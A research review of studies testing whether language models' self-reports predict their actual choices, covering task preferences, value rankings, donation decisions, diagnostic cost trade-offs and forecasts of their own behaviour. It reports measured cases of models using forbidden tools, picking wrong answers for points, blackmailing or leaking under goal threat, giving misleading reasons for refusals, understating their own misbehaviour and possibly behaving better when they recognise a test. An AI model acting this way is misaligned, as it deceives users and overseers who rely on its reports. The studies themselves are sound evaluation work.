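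Eleos reached a less favourable conclusion. It interviewed two intermediate versions of the model 259 times and ran automated tests comparing the tasks Claude said it preferred with the ones it chose. Claude's reports were largely consistent with one another, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. Claude tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic's summary gives no figure for how weak the match was.

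The restriction to harmless tasks makes the test much more informative. Assistants generally avoid harmful requests and can report that they do. If half the pairs paired a harmful task with a harmless one, a model could get all of those right, guess on the rest and score 75%.

The two tests seem to disagree about whether Claude chooses complex tasks. This may be because Anthropic's set included harmful tasks, or because the final model differed from the versions that Eleos tested. The wording of the question may also matter. When Anthropic asked Claude to pick the more helpful task, the ranking correlated at only 0.48 with its usual one, compared with 0.73 to 0.89 for the other rewordings. If the choices in Eleos's test seemed more like ordinary work, Claude may have chosen by helpfulness. This is speculation, but it would explain how the same self-report could be accurate in one test and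 inaccurate in the other.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict in a similar way. High-stakes ethical dilemmas were among its favourite tasks in Anthropic's test, but Wang and colleagues found that it avoided Quora questions asking for an ethical judgement. If the model said it liked ethical questions, the first result would support that report and the second would contradict it, so a useful report would have to specify the kind of ethical question.

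One of Mythos Preview's more specific reports did match its behaviour when it was free to refuse. In an interview, one version said it would write corporate "positivity-speak" only reluctantly. When Eleos told the model to write such text, it did so without protest. But when Eleos said that the user did not care whether the work got done, the model declined many of these tasks, though not other mundane ones. Direct instructions alone would not have revealed this preference.

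Recent Claude models warn people not to trust their self-reports. When Mythos Preview described its introspection, it consistently added that it could not verify whether the description was accurate. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as unusually sceptical of its own reports and notes that it repeatedly asked for them to be checked against its internal states. According to *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of that model, Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time, saying that it could not introspect.

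These warnings are sensible but weak evidence that the models have noticed their own errors. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty about its experiences to its training data, and often found texts about Claude's character containing the same doubts. A model could learn from such texts to say its reports are unreliable, just as it could learn to say it enjoys complex work. The warnings would be more useful if a model gave them mainly when its reports were wrong.

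### Allowing a model to have no preference

Most tests force a model to choose one of two options, even if it is indifferent or its answer would depend on the situation. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how much this affects the match between reports and choices. They gave 24 models pairs of values from a list of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, and asked which mattered more. They ranked the values once by these answers and once by the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas, then measured the match as the rank correlation between the two lists.

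When the models had to choose every time, the match varied widely and was often poor. It improved markedly when the researchers let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing the abstract values, and left those answers out of the ranking. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, although its decisions in the dilemmas came from the same forced choices as before.

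Forced answers probably make models look worse at self-report than they are. A model that ranks truthfulness and privacy equally must still name one, and this arbitrary answer counts as much in the ranking as a firm one. Allowing neutral answers improves the match, but only for the preferences a model states. Even the most decisive model gave a neutral answer to 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some models did so nearly every time.

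The correlation fell to around zero or below for many models when they could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas. Many models declined to take a side so often that the few remaining decisions could not support a reliable ranking, so the drop does not show that their reports had become false. A ranking also leaves out how much of one value a model would give up for another, which researchers can test by asking for exact trade-offs.

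The answer format also affected whether more capable models' stated preferences matched their choices more closely. Among the 16 models with a capability score, the match improved with capability when neutral answers were allowed only for the abstract values (a correlation of 0.58). When neutral answers were not allowed at all, the match had no clear relationship with capability.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' decisions fit their stated values. They put each model's ranking into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, and gave it the dilemmas again. A few small models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models. A written reminder of a model's stated values is therefore not a reliable way to make it follow them, at least with a list of this length. The dilemmas are only stories, so the experiment does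 not show what the models would do if they had to act.

### When stated preferences predict behaviour

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked models to state their preferences, then had them move around a virtual environment where they could choose between topics of conversation. After the models had explored freely, Tagliabue and Dung attached costs and rewards to the options to see whether the models would choose differently. They report reliable correlations between stated preferences and choices, though these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. They conclude that preference satisfaction could in principle serve as a measurable proxy for welfare in some current systems.

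Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found much closer agreement on a narrower subject. They asked five leading models which of two potential donation recipients each model preferred, covering every pair among 72. In separate queries, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the amounts also correlated with their preferences, at 0.80 to 0.91.

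These figures are impressive, but they partly reflect how similar the questions are. If a model says it prefers one recipient and then recommends that recipient, it has given nearly the same answer twice. The refusals are more informative, because a refusal isn't just another way to state a preference. All five models more often refused to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

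The link was much weaker when the models had to do work. Slama and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks involving web searches or computer security, though they ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

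Some of the models' explanations for their refusals were also misleading. When a model refused to answer a question about a passage, it sometimes said that answering would be cheating, although the pattern of its refusals suggested that the reason was the recipient. A model's stated ranking can therefore help predict when it will refuse, even if its explanation for a particular refusal is wrong.

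In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another from a terminal illness, and fitted a score to each outcome. The scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

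The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The researchers told them in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The prompts for each pair of texts differed only in this outcome, which the model had ranked high in one case and low in the other. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

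| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could have written better essays, that the judges could tell the difference, and that the models did not simply ignore the consequences in the prompt. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference, and offering larger benefits, such as saving 1,000 lives, didn't help either.

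Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between outcomes do not reveal desires that motivate a model, and their results support this for the tasks they tested. But the models had not claimed that they would work harder for a preferred outcome, so the results do not show that the models' reports were false. A model can tend to choose one outcome over another and still put the same effort into an essay whichever one it would lead to. Slama and colleagues, discussing their own weak results, suggest that developers may even have trained models to do this. A report about which outcome a model would choose should therefore not be used to predict how well it will work.

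Stated preferences can also fail to predict choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about their preferences to predict their choices in the last round of a game, when they no longer need to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would earn for themselves. Errors about their partners' earnings and effects on the environment varied by game and model.

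### What the missing outsider leaves open

Eleos, Mahajan and colleagues, Slama and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman, and Tagliabue and Dung all compared a model's statements with its own behaviour. None of them had another model predict that behaviour, so their results cannot show a self-prediction advantage or privileged access. Wang and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues did not collect self-reports, so their results cover only models' preferences, not how accurately models report them.

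Comparison with an outside predictor, such as another model's ranking, would matter most where a model's own ranking matches its advice well. If the five models that Slama and colleagues tested rank recipients in much the same way, one model's ranking might predict another model's advice nearly as well as that model's own ranking does.

A poor match is easier to interpret, because a report that fails to predict a model's choices is a poor guide to them, whether or not an outsider could predict them. An outsider's forecasts would help explain the failure. If another model could forecast which harmless tasks Mythos Preview picks, Mythos Preview lacked knowledge about itself that was available from outside. If no forecaster could, its choices among those tasks may have been too variable to predict. Researchers could also ask other models which tasks Mythos Preview prefers. If they also answered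 that it likes creative and complex work, its self-report would probably reflect a common idea of what an advanced AI enjoys.

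## Reporting the trade-offs behind medical decisions

Researchers can use medical diagnosis to measure how much of one goal a model would give up for another, because reducing one kind of diagnostic error usually increases another. A doctor who diagnoses an illness on every faint suspicion will miss few sick patients but raise many false alarms.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether models can state how they weigh these mistakes. They described patients to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings. The models judged whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred by answering that it could not decide.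 Separately, it gave numbers for how heavily a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral should be penalized.

### Inferring costs from diagnoses

Leave deferral aside for now, and suppose that a correct diagnosis costs nothing. Let p be the probability of illness, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A diagnosis of illness is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A diagnosis of health is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is pM. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost will therefore diagnose illness when

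(1 − p)F < pM.

Dividing both sides by F, and writing R for M/F, gives 1 − p < pR, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + R).

The worse a missed illness is compared with a false alarm, the less probable the illness has to be before the chooser diagnoses it. Doctors have long used rules of this kind. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, where the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

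Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's stated R is 9, meaning that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. But it does so only above 25%, so its revealed R is 3. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, diagnosing illness in a patient with a 15% probability of illness has an expected loss of 0.85. Diagnosing health has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 under the stated R, but only 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 under the revealed R. The model therefore diagnoses health, although its stated R implies that it will diagnose illness.

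The same disagreement arises for all patients between 10% and 25% and no others, so a badly wrong report could still match most of a model's decisions if few patients fell in that range.

Models don't switch cleanly from one diagnosis to the other at a threshold, so Yamin and colleagues fit a rule that allows for some randomness:

P(diagnose illness) = exp(−(1 − p)F) / [exp(−(1 − p)F) + exp(−pM)].

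With F = 4 and M = 12, which keep R at 3, the model would diagnose illness 17% of the time when p is 15%, half the time when p is 25%, and 92% of the time when p is 40%. The researchers fit F and M the same way as Bradley–Terry scores. Doubling both would make the switch to diagnosing illness sharper but leave the threshold at 25%, so the researchers interpret only ratios such as R.

The full rule includes deferral as a third option with a fixed penalty. If that penalty is half the penalty for a false alarm and R is 3, the best choice is to diagnose health when the probability of illness is below about 17%, defer between 17% and 50%, and diagnose illness above 50%. If R is 9, deferral becomes the best choice at about 6%. The patient at 15% would therefore get a deferral under the stated R of 9 and a diagnosis of health under the revealed R of 3.

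### How well the stated costs matched the decisions

For each patient, Yamin and colleagues used the model's probability and a set of costs to find the action with the lowest expected cost, then checked whether the model had chosen it. They did this with three sets of costs: those the model stated for the condition in general, those it stated after reading about the patient, and those they had fitted to its choices.

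| Share of decisions matched | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Random guessing among the three possible actions would match a third of the decisions, so GPT-5 Minimal's stated costs matched its decisions less often than guessing would. Reading about the patient first made two of the models' reports slightly more accurate and DeepSeek-R1's less accurate.

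All four models tended to describe missing an illness as much worse than raising a false alarm, but their decisions implied a smaller difference. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated how bad deferring was, so they deferred more readily than their self-reports would justify.

The size of the gap between stated and fitted costs depends heavily on the diabetes cases. In those cases, GPT-5 Minimal's stated costs matched none of its decisions, while its fitted costs matched 98.6%. This could easily happen if the model deferred on nearly every patient while its stated costs never favoured deferral. Yamin and colleagues report that models almost always deferred in some conditions. A model that always defers is easy to fit, but its choices show very little about how it weighs a miss against a false alarm.

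Across only the other three conditions, GPT-5 High averages 64% with its stated costs and 73% with its fitted costs. Llama averages slightly more with its stated costs (59%) than with its fitted ones (57%). This can happen because the fitting maximises the probability of all the choices together, not the number of exact matches. The evidence of poor reporting is therefore strong for GPT-5 Minimal and DeepSeek-R1, moderate for GPT-5 High and weak for Llama.

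The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Yamin and colleagues told each model that it was helping to design a system for clinical decisions, and asked what the relative costs "should be" rather than which costs the model itself used. A doctor could sincerely think that a miss should count nine times as much as a false alarm and still practise as if it counted three times as much. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that physicians' decisions do diverge from the values they state. By contrast, Plunkett and colleagues asked how heavily the model weighed each feature, and their models reported their trained weights with moderate accuracy.

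The models' answers are thus stated preferences about how medicine should work, and only indirectly reports about themselves. All four models erred in the same direction, which fits this reading because medical writing often stresses the danger of missing an illness. The mismatch still means that a hospital could not rely on a model's account of the right trade-off to predict how the model would treat its patients. The mismatch is much weaker evidence that the models lack self-knowledge.

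### How far to trust the fitted costs

Yamin and colleagues scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to estimate them, which favours those costs in the comparison. The fit adjusts only three numbers for each model and condition, too few to store the individual decisions. Still, a fairer test would estimate the costs from half of the patients and score them on the other half.

Decisions outside the original fit provide some evidence for the fitted costs. The researchers told the models which costs to use and measured how much their decisions improved by that standard. They also predicted each model's improvement from its original fitted costs and stated probabilities, assuming that it would adopt the new costs perfectly. Predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead used costs fitted to the models' new decisions,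 which suggests that most of the prediction error came from models adopting the new costs imperfectly. The fitted costs therefore seem to reflect how the models choose, at least when the prompt changes only the costs.

The method also assumes that the model's stated probabilities are the ones that guide its decisions. Suppose a model diagnoses illness whenever it reports a probability above 25%, but its reports are half the probabilities it acts on. Its real threshold is then 50%, so its R is 1, not 3. The model might state its trade-off correctly and still appear to have misreported it.

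Yamin and colleagues checked for several versions of this problem. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the fitted cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports for each patient changed them by less than 2%. Mentioning the costs when asking for the probability barely changed the ratios, except Llama's. These checks make random error an unlikely explanation, but the first two would not detect a model that consistently understated every probability.

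Many of the same researchers looked for such a discrepancy in the same four models and medical tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether a model's decision helps to predict the patient's true condition once its stated probability is known. It should not help if the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient. The decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and condition, reducing the error by 15% on average for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the other models.

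Stated probabilities seem to be better measures in newer models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects, including kidney disease. They inferred a single underlying degree of belief from some of a model's answers, then used it to predict the others. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive accuracy of all the other answers combined. It was much less predictive in weak models.

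Even if both the costs and the probability are right, a model may fail to combine them correctly. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six models the costs of each mistake and asked for a probability and a decision in the same reply. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the costs in the prompt and the probability they had just stated. These models had only 2 billion to 12 billion parameters, so the large models in the diagnosis experiment probably make this mistake less often. But poor calculation may still cause some of the mismatch between their stated costs and their decisions, and a better self-report would not remove that part.

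### Whether there is one trade-off to report

Yamin and colleagues gave each model the probability it had stated for each patient in an earlier conversation, then asked for a diagnosis again. The models became more decisive, and the revealed cost of deferring rose relative to the cost of a false alarm. This was the most puzzling result in the diagnosis experiment, because a model with fixed costs that was already acting on that probability should have made the same decisions. The fitted costs also described the decisions better when the prompt included the probability, matching 85% of Llama's and all of GPT-5 High's.

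The wording of the deferral question may explain part of this. The researchers asked whether the model could make a decision and counted "No" as a deferral. A model might answer "No" because it has not worked out a probability, and "Yes" once the prompt contains one. Its frequent deferrals would then reflect uncertainty about what it could judge, and the fitted costs would wrongly count them as a preference for deferring.

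Giving the models accurate probabilities had a similar effect. The researchers predicted how much this would improve each model's decisions if it still weighed mistakes the same way, and the predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they allowed this weighing to change, the correlation was 0.75. New information about a patient thus seemed to change how the models weighed mistakes, which would not happen with an ideal chooser.

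Newer models come closer to having a single trade-off when they can't defer. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, whether patients in 1,248 short case descriptions should go to the emergency department immediately. Each model answered at three reasoning settings. One cost ratio generally accounted for 80% to 100% of a model's decisions at a given setting and with a given prompt, but the ratio varied widely between models and changed with the reasoning setting. The researchers did not ask the models to report their own ratios, but a report that was right at one setting could have been wrong at another.

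The way a question presents the trade-off can also change a model's threshold. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms: an instruction to act if the probability was at least 10%, a statement that a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that won nine points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. All three imply a threshold of 10%. Weaker models used different thresholds for different forms, and often required a higher probability to accept the bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined closely, showed little of this effect. Because the prompts supplied the trade-off, the experiment tested whether models follow one consistently, not whether they have one of their own.

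Models answer consistently when the prompt stays the same. Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, and asked about each one ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in ten on 82% of the dilemmas. The 25 physicians who took part were much more divided, and on 24 of the dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' recommendations were therefore not random, even where medicine has no agreed answer.

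A model can thus have a stable trade-off under one prompt and a different one under another. For GPT-5 High, no single set of costs would describe both its usual diagnoses and those it makes after reading its own probability estimate. An accurate report would have to describe how the model's willingness to defer depends on whether the prompt includes a probability. Yamin and colleagues asked for only three numbers, so the models could not report this dependence.

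## Questions about oneself compared with questions about AI assistants in general

If a model's choices depend on the situation, an accurate self-report has to say when the model is more likely to make each choice. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know this about themselves. They measured how often models lied, broke rules or gave in to users under different conditions, then asked the models to predict those rates. They asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". A model with special knowledge of itself should predict its own behaviour better when asked about itself than when asked about agents in general.

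The study covers nine kinds of behaviour in six smaller models and three leading ones, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It includes the leading models both with and without written reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

### One evaluation from start to finish

One of the nine evaluations measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers ask the model 20 questions in each subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is right. The rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. If it gets 16 astronomy questions right and abandons 4 of those answers, its rate for astronomy is 25%.

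For a plain self-report, the model reads a short description of the situation and estimates how many times out of 100 it would switch to the user's answer. In a version that gives it more information, the model reads the actual questions and objections one at a time and predicts what it would do in each case. The average of these predictions is its forecast for the subject.

The score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across subjects. It is high if the model forecasts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often, even if all its forecasts are too low. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, so it scored zero because its forecasts didn't distinguish between subjects. When it was given the actual questions, it scored 0.20. The researchers got a better forecast, scoring 0.37, by averaging other models' rates without asking Llama anything.

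Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because 20 questions give only a rough estimate of a model's true rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and that chance adds errors with a standard deviation of 10. The share of the measured variation that is real is then

15² / (15² + 10²) = 0.69,

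and the highest correlation a forecaster can expect is the square root of this, 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar call this the noise ceiling and estimate it by simulating repeated measurements. They left out a model's results on an evaluation if less than half of the variation was real, or if its behaviour never varied. When models read the exact questions, their forecasts typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noisy measurements explain little of their weakness.

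The researchers compared 15 methods of prediction. Some gave the forecaster more information, such as the model's measured rates in other conditions. Others changed the form of the question, for example by asking in which of two situations the model was more likely to act. In the generic-subject control, the forecaster reads the same material but predicts what capable AI agents in general would do, and the researchers score this prediction against the behaviour of the model that made it.

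### Which of the behaviours are preferences

Six of the nine behaviours come close to preferences, because the model can take either of two actions, such as following an airline's policy or giving an insistent customer what they want. Dropping a correct answer is better described as a tendency, because the model may have reassessed the answer rather than preferred to agree. Demographic bias is also a tendency, because it is a pattern across many decisions about loans or jobs, none of which offers the model a choice about whether to be biased. Answering exam questions correctly is an ability, and to predict it a model must identify the right answers as well as predict its own.

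| Behaviour | Self-report from a description | Self-prediction from the exact material | Same question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Choices* | | | |
| Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Picks an answer it believes wrong to earn more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Breaks an airline's policy for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Hands the customer over to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
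| Asserts something it does not believe | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Blackmails, leaks or lets someone die when its goal is under threat | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| *Tendencies* | | | |
| Drops a correct answer | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Treats people differently by age, race or sex | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| *Ability* | | | |
| Answers exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Models predicted their own choices poorly even when they had the exact material in front of them. The question about the model itself did clearly better than the generic one only on the two airline behaviours. These are among the behaviours that vary most between models, so an advantage there would be useful. But each of these correlations covers only seven conditions per model, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the target about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. The airline tasks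 also involve long conversations, and the model saw only the beginning of each, so its poor forecasts may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting such conversations.

None of the evaluations included questions about which tasks a model would rather do. The results therefore concern preferences about rules, honesty and harm, and are only indirectly relevant to task preferences, such as preferring metaphors to temperature conversion.

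### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The averages over all nine evaluations show that more information helps, but that being the model in question does not.

| What the forecaster had, and whom it described | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description, the model itself | 0.04 |
| A description, AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured history, the model itself | 0.19 |
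| The same history, read by an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact material, the model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact material, AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact material, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, with no question asked | 0.53 |

With the exact material, the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. In a paired comparison, the estimated effect of asking about the model itself is between −0.10 and +0.03, so asking this way has at most a very small advantage.

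The 0.35 figure comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, so it does not show that any one of those models predicts the target's behaviour better than the target does. A fairer test scores each model's answers against its own behaviour and against that of every other model. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, a self-advantage of 0.02. This small difference suggests that the models' answers about themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general.

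The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which may be better than the smaller models at reading a history. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the histories of all six. A model's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.24 when the history was its own and 0.25 when it belonged to another model, so the histories were useful, but no more so to the models that had produced them.

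As a further control, the researchers removed whatever the average behaviour of other models could predict and checked whether a model's own forecasts explained any of what remained. Plain self-reports did not clearly do so. Forecasts from the exact material did, with a small correlation of 0.12, mostly on demographic bias and dropped answers. This could reflect some self-knowledge, but it could also reflect ordinary information about the questions that the average of the other models misses, so 0.12 is better read as an upper limit on the contribution of self-knowledge.

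Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person for the six smaller models, so that only the subject of the final question differed. This addressed two possible objections, that the generic question is easier because it asks for a frequency, and that a model reading "you" in the description still answers about itself when asked about AI agents in general. The correlations were then 0.07 for the question about the model and 0.06 for the generic one. With the exact material, they were 0.37 and 0.38.

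### How asking about "you" changes the answer

Models gave more favourable answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they read only a description and 9 points lower when they read the exact material. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves.

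Part of the explanation seems to be that models treat "Would you do this?" as a request to state a policy. In the check on wording, 72% of the individual answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents. A model might reply that it would not give in, yet the same model gave a high figure for a typical assistant, reasoning that such systems give weight to a confident user. The medical models that stated how heavily a missed illness should count may also have been stating a policy instead of describing their own behavior.

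Spelling out the behaviour made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models, predicted on average that it would pick the overvalued wrong answer 75% of the time. When the prompt explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%.

Models might know their rates but be unwilling to admit them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model says only how many items on a list it would do, and the researchers compare its counts for lists with and without the sensitive item, so the model never has to admit to that item directly. The rates estimated this way had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Reluctance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failure, although the researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

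Changing "you" to "AI agents" in a question makes models' answers less flattering on average, but not always more accurate. Given only a description, models understated their rates by an average of 19 percentage points when asked about themselves and 7 when asked about AI agents. But the typical size of the error was about the same, at 25 and 27 percentage points, because the generic answers were sometimes much too high. When the question was about picking wrong answers to earn points, the self-reports were 2 percentage points too low on average, while the generic answers were 31 too high.

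### Scale and the limits of the study

On the four evaluations that need only short text replies, the leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models'. They scored 0.02 higher, with an uncertainty range from −0.12 to +0.17. When shown the exact material, the leading models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32, but the leading models did no worse when the question was about AI assistants in general instead of themselves.

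That range is too wide to rule out a modest improvement with scale. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports, but the correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. The researchers queried the models between June and August 2026 and used only low settings for written reasoning, so stronger models and longer reasoning remain untested.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never blackmailed, leaked or let someone die in any of 24 conditions, so there was no variation for them to predict, and the researchers left those results out. A model that correctly says it would never do something has reported accurately, but a correlation can't measure that accuracy when the behaviour never varies. Such a model may also have recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would, which the study could not detect.

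Some of the estimates rest on few conditions, and the model-specific share of a behaviour depends on which other models it is compared with. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before they scored the final data. Nine held, including the prediction that asking about the model itself has no real advantage, one held partly, and three failed. One of the failed predictions concerned an apparent advantage of asking about the model itself on forbidden tools and exam questions, which appeared in the data they used to choose their settings but not in the final data.

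### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know how they behave, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their own measured answers to yes-or-no questions from Anthropic in 151 categories. In each training example, the model reads several questions of one kind and estimates how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "Yes". The correct answer is the rate the researchers measured.

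Training a model to report its own behaviour accurately is difficult because the same weights produce both the report and the behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a model answers "Yes" to 80% of the questions of one kind, and researchers train it to report 80%. The training changes its weights, and it now answers "Yes" to only 68%, so its report is accurate only for the model before training. The researchers can go back to the original model and train it to report 68% instead, but this training also changes its answers, perhaps to 66.8%.

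The report is accurate only if the number the model learns is also its rate after learning it. Such a number is called a fixed point. If training the original model to report x% always leaves it with a rate of 60 + 0.1x, the fixed point is where

x = 60 + 0.1x,

which is about 66.7%, and a few rounds get very close. This works because the final rate depends only weakly on the number in the training examples. If a change of one point in that number moved the behaviour by more than one point, repeated rounds would usually move away from the fixed point.

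Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. They scored the models on how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "Yes" than when it means saying "No", a habit that differs a lot between models. All four models came to predict this habit much better. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, so one round brought it close to a fixed point. Llama's changed most, and its reports partly described its earlier behaviour. In a variant, models learned to state how far they departed from a typical model. The correlation between Llama's reports and its own new behaviour rose from 0.47 to 0.84, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from −0.12 to 0.58.

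Binder and colleagues recorded Llama's answers again after training it. Without that step, researchers can mistake a model's knowledge of its earlier version for knowledge of itself.

Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41 after training, but Gemma had become more like other models, and their average behaviour now predicted it better by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be self-knowledge. For Llama, the same subtraction leaves 0.09. Training brought no consistent gain on dropped answers or exam questions.

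### One answer and a rate across many situations

These results seem to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which models predicted their own answers better than an outsider could. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two experiments tested different kinds of knowledge. In the 2024 experiment, fine-tuning only had to teach the model to report a property of its next answer, which a single forward pass already computes. How often the model would abandon a correct answer in astronomy is a rate across many separate conversations, so training can teach the model that rate as a fact, but the model can't read it from a single pass.

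They tested this by repeating the 2024 kind of training, with 30,000 examples that each concerned a single prompt.

| Model | Accuracy about a single answer, before and after | Self-reported rates, correlation before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

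All four models learned to predict single answers, but their reports about broader behaviour hardly changed. The two experiments' results are therefore compatible, because a model can have privileged access to its next answer without being able to describe its general behaviour any better than an outsider can.

The distinction does not explain everything. Models that read the exact material forecast one exchange at a time, which they should have been able to simulate, but the training did not reliably improve these forecasts either. Llama's rose from 0.45 to 0.50, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.40 to 0.33. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models struggle to account for how their replies vary between attempts. They propose having a model write its reply to each item before forecasting, to test whether it can simulate itself but normally doesn't.

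The researchers asked models to predict how another, named model would do on particular exam questions. The predictions correlated more strongly with the forecaster's own results (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). This is some sign that the forecasters worked through the questions themselves and used the result whichever model they were asked about. If so, they used privileged information without recognizing that it was about themselves, much like the self-simulation that Singh and colleagues describe. But this finding comes from the exploratory data, and the self-advantage on exam questions did not hold in the final test.

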